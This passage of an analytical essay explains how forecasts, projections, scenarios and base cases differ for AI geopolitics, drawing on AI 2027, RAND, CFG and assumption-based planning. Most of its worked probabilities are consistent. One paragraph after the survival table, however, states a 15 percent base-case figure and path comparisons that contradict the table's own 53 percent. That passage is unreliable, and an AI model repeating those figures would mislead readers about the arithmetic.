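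The two blocs could also absorb the coalition's potential members before it forms. In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department that called Pax Silica incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The department had not confirmed whether it would send the letter. The letter appeared to be aimed at China's rival organisation, but Brookings notes that the wording could also cover an independent project by American allies. According to Marks in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*, the political scientist Michael Beckley expects that most states will eventually have to choose a patron. If Japan, South Korea and the EU accepted exclusive terms in return for secure access to American models, they would have more AI to use, but the coalition would lose the members it most needs.

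## Why a base case is not a prediction

A world led by the United States, with China a close second, is a natural starting point for anyone planning around AI today. A planner can sensibly start there and still think this world probably won't last, because several separate conditions would all have to keep holding.

### Four kinds of statement about the future

A forecast gives the probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date. A projection shows what would happen if certain conditions, usually current policies, continued. A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail to show that its parts fit together. A base case is the scenario that planners test their plans against first, usually because they think it is more likely than any other single scenario. People often confuse the four, although different evidence counts against each.

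| | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A 20 percent chance (an invented figure) that China mass-produces chips with its own EUV machines before 2030 | Events given a 20 percent chance happen much more or less often than one time in five |
| Projection | Data centres use about 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies | The policies continue and the result is still very different |
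| Scenario | RAND's Cold War 2 | Its parts contradict one another |
| Base case | The United States leads and China stays close behind | Another scenario becomes more likely |

The data-centre figure comes from the IEA, which updated its main projection in November 2026 in *The Stated Policies Scenario*. The 2025 edition had three main scenarios, and the IEA's *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy* stresses that none of them is a forecast. In one, governments adopt the policies they say they intend to, and global fossil-fuel use peaks before 2030, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*. In another, only the laws already in force apply, and fossil-fuel demand climbs well above the first path through 2050. The two results are compatible because they assume different policies.

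To turn a projection into a forecast, an analyst also needs the chance that the policies continue:

P(event) = P(event if policies continue) × P(they continue) + P(event if they change) × P(they change)

Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance if policies continue and a 30 percent chance if they change, and policies have a 60 percent chance of continuing. The forecast is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 60 percent. A shock can also make a projection wrong even if policies don't change. *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026) reports that the 2026 outlook highlights "profound uncertainty" after the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which earlier projections had not assumed.

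RAND's eight scenarios are even further from forecasts, since Pavel and colleagues deliberately included unlikely ones. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned, writing about Pearl Harbor, that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" and then ignore it. A government that prepares only for likely events has no plan for a rare one that could ruin it.

### "AI 2027", a scenario meant to be accurate

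Some scenarios are attempts at prediction. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe how a fictional American company might build superhuman AI while a Chinese rival chases it. Their stated goal is "predictive accuracy". They extended existing trends, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

AI 2027 is specific enough to check. It predicted that in mid-2026 China would have about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, with chips about three years behind the frontier and models about six months behind. Recent estimates are close, at 10 to 12 percent of compute, about four years for chips and mostly four to eight months for models. AI 2027 also predicted that Beijing would start merging China's AI developers into one national project, but Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba are still separate companies.

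The good guesses cover the part of the story that was easier to predict. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that their forecast is much less well grounded after 2026, when AI starts to speed up its own development. In 2027, their fictional AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to beating people at every task. They think this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower.

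Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a firm date. In November 2025 its authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose an analyst gives the AI it describes a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80 percent chance that the AI does not arrive that year. The median, the first year by which the total chance passes one half, is 2029.

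*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that futures with fast AI progress should be easier to predict than most, because access to the best AI would outweigh everything else. The argument has some merit. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and we can often say who will win a chess game without knowing the moves. But the argument works only if rivals can't copy the leader or stop it, and a planner can't use it to judge whether the leading country would control its own AI.

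### The odds that a base case survives

Suppose six developments could each break the base case. Each has a 10 percent chance of happening within the planning period, and none affects the others. The base case survives only if all six fail to happen:

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

The base case has a 53 percent chance of holding, even though each threat on its own looks unlikely. If each threat had a 15 percent chance of occurring, the base case's chance would fall to 38 percent. These probabilities are illustrations, not estimates.

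| Chance of each break | Base case survives | One particular break and no other | At least one break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 4% | 26% |
| 10% | 53% | 6% | 47% |
| 15% | 38% | 7% | 62% |
| 20% | 26% | 7% | 74% |

The base case has a 15 percent chance of holding, so it will probably fail, but it is still about twice as likely as any other single path. The next most likely paths, in which exactly one particular thing goes wrong, have a chance of about 7 percent each. Planners should therefore start with the base case but expect to switch to another path.

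However, which scenario is most likely depends on how the planner divides up the alternatives. The six paths with exactly one break have a combined chance of 40 percent, slightly more than the base case. If the planner grouped them into one scenario called "something goes wrong", that scenario would be the most likely.

The length of the planning period matters just as much. If each of the six threats has a 10 percent chance of occurring every two years, the base case has a 53 percent chance of lasting two years but only a 15 percent chance of lasting six (0.9¹⁸). OpenAI's scenarios cover two years, while a power plant or a chip factory has to pay for itself over decades. A base case that works for those scenarios could therefore be a poor guide for such long-term investments.

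### When one cause moves several risks

Real threats to the base case affect one another, and this changes the odds that it holds. Suppose there are six threats, any one of which would break it, and each has a 10 percent chance of occurring. If the threats are independent, the base case has a 53 percent chance of holding. That chance falls to 40 percent if no two threats ever occur together, and rises to 90 percent if a single cause always sets off all six.

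Tighter American export controls could widen the American lead by denying China chips, but they could also speed up Chinese chipmaking by guaranteeing customers for Huawei. The two developments would break the base case in opposite directions, probably years apart. Suppose there is an even chance that Washington tightens its controls and that, once it has decided, neither development makes the other more or less likely.

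| | Controls tighten | Controls stay the same | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American lead grows out of reach | 16% | 4% | 10% |
| Chinese chipmaking catches up | 16% | 4% | 10% |
| Neither happens | 71% | 92% | 81% |

On average, the base case has an 81 percent chance of holding, the same as with two independent 10 percent risks. But that chance is 21 points lower if Washington tightens its controls. A planner who looked only at the average would miss how much depends on the government's own decision. Tighter controls are not necessarily a mistake, since a government might welcome a departure from the base case that works in its favour.

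Scenario builders try to limit this problem when they choose their factors. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), started with 25 factors and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. These were still partly linked. Nine yes-or-no factors make 512 combinations, and CFG discarded many as implausible. For example, it ruled out an all-out arms race in which AI had not begun to automate AI research, because it thought such a race would not happen without that automation.

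### Testing a policy in more than one world

Sullivan and Feldman write that Washington "does not need another prediction about the AI age". In their procedure, officials start with a base case, the world they think most likely, and ask whether each major policy makes sense in it. They then ask how to avoid or soften the worst worlds, even unlikely ones. Finally, they hedge by working out which policies succeed in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do serious harm if the base case were wrong.

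If World Five is the base case, with bounded AI, breakthroughs that are hard to copy and a China that is racing, export controls make sense because they slow China down. But they could backfire in World Seven, where copying is easy. Washington can withhold a chip licence this year and grant it next year, but it can't take back chips already in China. That favours caution about selling while it is unclear which world we are in. More electricity and more skilled researchers would help in almost every world. A second Manhattan Project would be much harder to reverse than a refused chip licence.

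Hedging against an unlikely scenario can be worth the money. If a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cost $500 billion, a programme that halves the damage saves $25 billion on average, so it is worth buying for $20 billion.

Sullivan and Feldman also want a plan ready for each of the eight worlds, and want intelligence agencies to track the pace of progress, the speed of copying and Chinese investment. But they give no method for choosing the base case or setting its odds, so two officials could follow the procedure from different base cases and recommend opposite policies.

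### Starting from the plan's assumptions

RAND developed a different method for the US Army, whose planners were trying to look 25 to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, objected to planning around one most likely world, because in very uncertain times no single world is likely. They start with something planners can know now, which is what their existing plan takes for granted. The method has five steps:

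1. List the plan's assumptions and find the load-bearing ones, whose failure would force major changes.
2. Ask which of them could plausibly fail within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts, events or thresholds that would show an assumption getting weaker or stronger.
4. Take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to turn out as the planner wants.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

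The term "load-bearing" comes from a later book of the same title, Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*. The book uses a dinner date to illustrate shaping and hedging actions. If the car is unreliable, taking it to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour to lend you theirs is a hedging action.

The second step is the hardest, because people tend to imagine the future as an extension of the present. To avoid this, RAND asked 16 officers and analysts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army did in it. Their questions showed which changes they thought could matter most.

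Even careful planners can misjudge what is plausible. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Planners could imagine that assumption failing because of an invasion, a request from the Europeans to leave, or public pressure at home to withdraw. The disappearance of the Soviet threat would not have seemed the most plausible cause, but that is what happened. Dewar and colleagues therefore advise planners not to dismiss unlikely ways an assumption could fail too early.

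The oil company Shell did something similar before it built an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The project depended on high gas prices, which could collapse if the Soviet Union opened up and sold more gas to Europe. Shell's planners wrote a scenario about this and named Mikhail Gorbachev as one possible reformer to watch. As hedges, Shell worked to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier. Dewar and colleagues took this favourable example from a book on strategic planning, so it illustrates how the method can work without showing how often it does.

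### Signposts for a US-led world with two powers

The next table applies the method to the base case in which the United States leads and China stays close behind. The thresholds are judgements. The one-year threshold in the first row comes from CFG, which calls an American lead of less than a year narrow.

| Load-bearing assumption | Signpost that it is failing | Direction of break |
|---|---|---|
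| China can keep up with American models | The best Chinese models trail by more than a year, and the lag keeps growing | One power, the United States |
| Chinese chipmaking stays far behind | CXMT makes 100,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory a month before the end of 2028, and a Chinese developer trains a near-frontier model entirely on Chinese chips | Two equal powers, or China ahead |
| American companies can pay for and power new data centres | Their spending falls for two years while Chinese chip output keeps growing | Two equal powers, or China ahead |
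| Customers abroad can still switch supplier | Huawei exports AI chips in large numbers, and popular Chinese models run badly on Nvidia's | China ahead |
| Frontier training stays expensive | A developer matches the frontier with a small data centre | Many powers, or none in control |
| Middle powers stay divided | A coalition agrees on a common budget of at least $100 billion a year and one organisation to build its model | Three powers |

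Taiwan has no row of its own because a war or blockade there would threaten several assumptions. It could slow American data centres, cut off the foreign chips that Chinese developers rely on, and lead middle powers to pool their money. Dewar and colleagues noted that a single signpost can indicate that several assumptions are failing. In 1985, signs that the Soviet Union was about to break up would have cast doubt on assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military bases and NATO.

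A good signpost is also clear and hard to fake. Huawei's announcements are poor signposts because the company benefits if people think export controls have failed. Independent evidence of how much memory CXMT ships is better. One late model release is also weak evidence, so the signpost in the first row is a lag that keeps growing.

The method also helps planners decide when to act. They can wait for a signpost only if it will appear early enough for the action to work. Middle powers would probably argue in public for years over a common budget, so Washington can wait to decide how to respond. A jump in AI ability could happen inside a company months before the public sees the model, so waiting for the release would leave little time to secure the model against theft. Better security is therefore worth paying for before any signpost appears.

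### Objections to working this way

Scenarios are hard to score. Analysts often grade a forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A scenario with no probability can't be scored this way, and a set of eight broad ones will probably contain something that looks right afterwards. Assumption-based planning is also hard to evaluate, because, as Dewar admits, it is difficult to count the surprises it has prevented. In 1993 Dewar and colleagues proposed judging it by whether planners find it useful, but planners could find a method useful without making better decisions. The individual claims in a scenario are easier to check than the whole, as the comparison of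 "AI 2027" with 2026 shows.

Adding detail to a story also often makes it more convincing, even though it can never make the story more probable. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the more detailed story more likely the conjunction fallacy. Scenario writers still want vivid detail because it helps people think of responses. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that being concrete made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. These are good reasons to keep the detail, but a writer can also state how unlikely the full story is.

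Many scenario writers decline to give odds. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios, from stalled progress to AI that broadly surpasses people. They assign no probabilities and find the evidence too weak to rule any out. This is honest about the uncertainty, but readers who see four scenarios side by side may assume each has a 25 percent chance.

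People can also come to expect the base case to happen. Dewar warns that an organisation's old assumptions become part of its culture until nobody can challenge them. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* does not make predictions or give likelihoods, but the government's chief scientific adviser hopes that departments will use it as a "shared baseline". This would make their plans easier to compare, but it could also lead every department to make the same mistake. Even specialists can confuse scenarios with predictions. Energy Central's *IEA's back to the future policy analysis* refers to the IEA's stated-policy "forecasts" in an item about how to read the agency's scenarios. Analysts can best guard against this by setting a date to review the base case and deciding in advance which signposts would lead them to abandon it.

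People can use scenarios to argue for what they already want. The International Energy Agency (IEA) dropped its Current Policies Scenario in 2020 and brought it back in 2025. The IEA describes the scenario as exploratory and not aimed at any outcome, but Carbon Brief reports that the agency revived it after pressure from the Trump administration. OPEC, the oil exporters' group, quickly presented the scenario as proof that no peak in oil or gas demand was coming. The IEA replied that the scenario was only one possible pathway.

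Well-meant choices about which scenarios to include can also mislead readers. CFG left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. The reason it gave was that they were less relevant to policy, not that they were unlikely. A reader who missed that explanation could conclude that powerful open models lead to disaster. This is a good reason to ask which futures a set of scenarios leaves out, but not to give up on scenarios. Policy arguments made without scenarios still depend on assumptions about the future, and usually leave those assumptions unstated.

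### Putting odds on the signposts

Forecasts and scenarios work better together. The question "How many AI powers will there be in 2035?" has one answer, years away, so forecasters can learn very little from it. A scenario's signposts can have dates a year or two ahead, which gives forecasters many more results to score.

CFG has taken a step in this direction by giving its factors measurable thresholds. It also compared its scenarios with a forecast from Metaculus, a prediction platform, about a test of AI research skills. A strong reference solution scores 1 on the test. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 1.21, the same as CFG's figure for its Take-off scenario. CFG chose not to say how likely each scenario was, but readers could see which ones best fitted the forecast.

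Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from foreign policy experts to questions about 2035. About 46 percent expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI, and 54 percent expected the ability to spread to dozens. Only 10 percent answered near the middle of the scale, so an average of the answers would describe a world that few respondents expect. These percentages are shares of experts, not probabilities. Most respondents were based in North America. Answers also varied by age, and 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 or over.

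The survey also asked what would change the experts' minds. More than 65 percent said that a major open-source frontier release would spread the ability to build frontier AI, and 53 percent said that a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate it. Governments can rehearse such events. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants work out the implications of a crisis that is also a signpost on the way to transformative AI, while someone playing the national security adviser guides the discussion.

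Once a signpost has odds, a planner can calculate how much it should change the base case. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Chinese chipmaking will catch up. If it is going to, there is a 60 percent chance that a Chinese developer trains a near-frontier model on Chinese chips by a certain date. If it isn't, the chance is 10 percent. When that model appears, the chance that Chinese chipmaking will catch up rises to:

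(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

If the other five threats stay independent and at 10 percent each, the base case's chance of survival falls from 53 to 35 percent. If the date passes without such a model, the chance that Chinese chipmaking will catch up falls to about 5 percent, and the base case's chance of survival rises from 53 to 56 percent.
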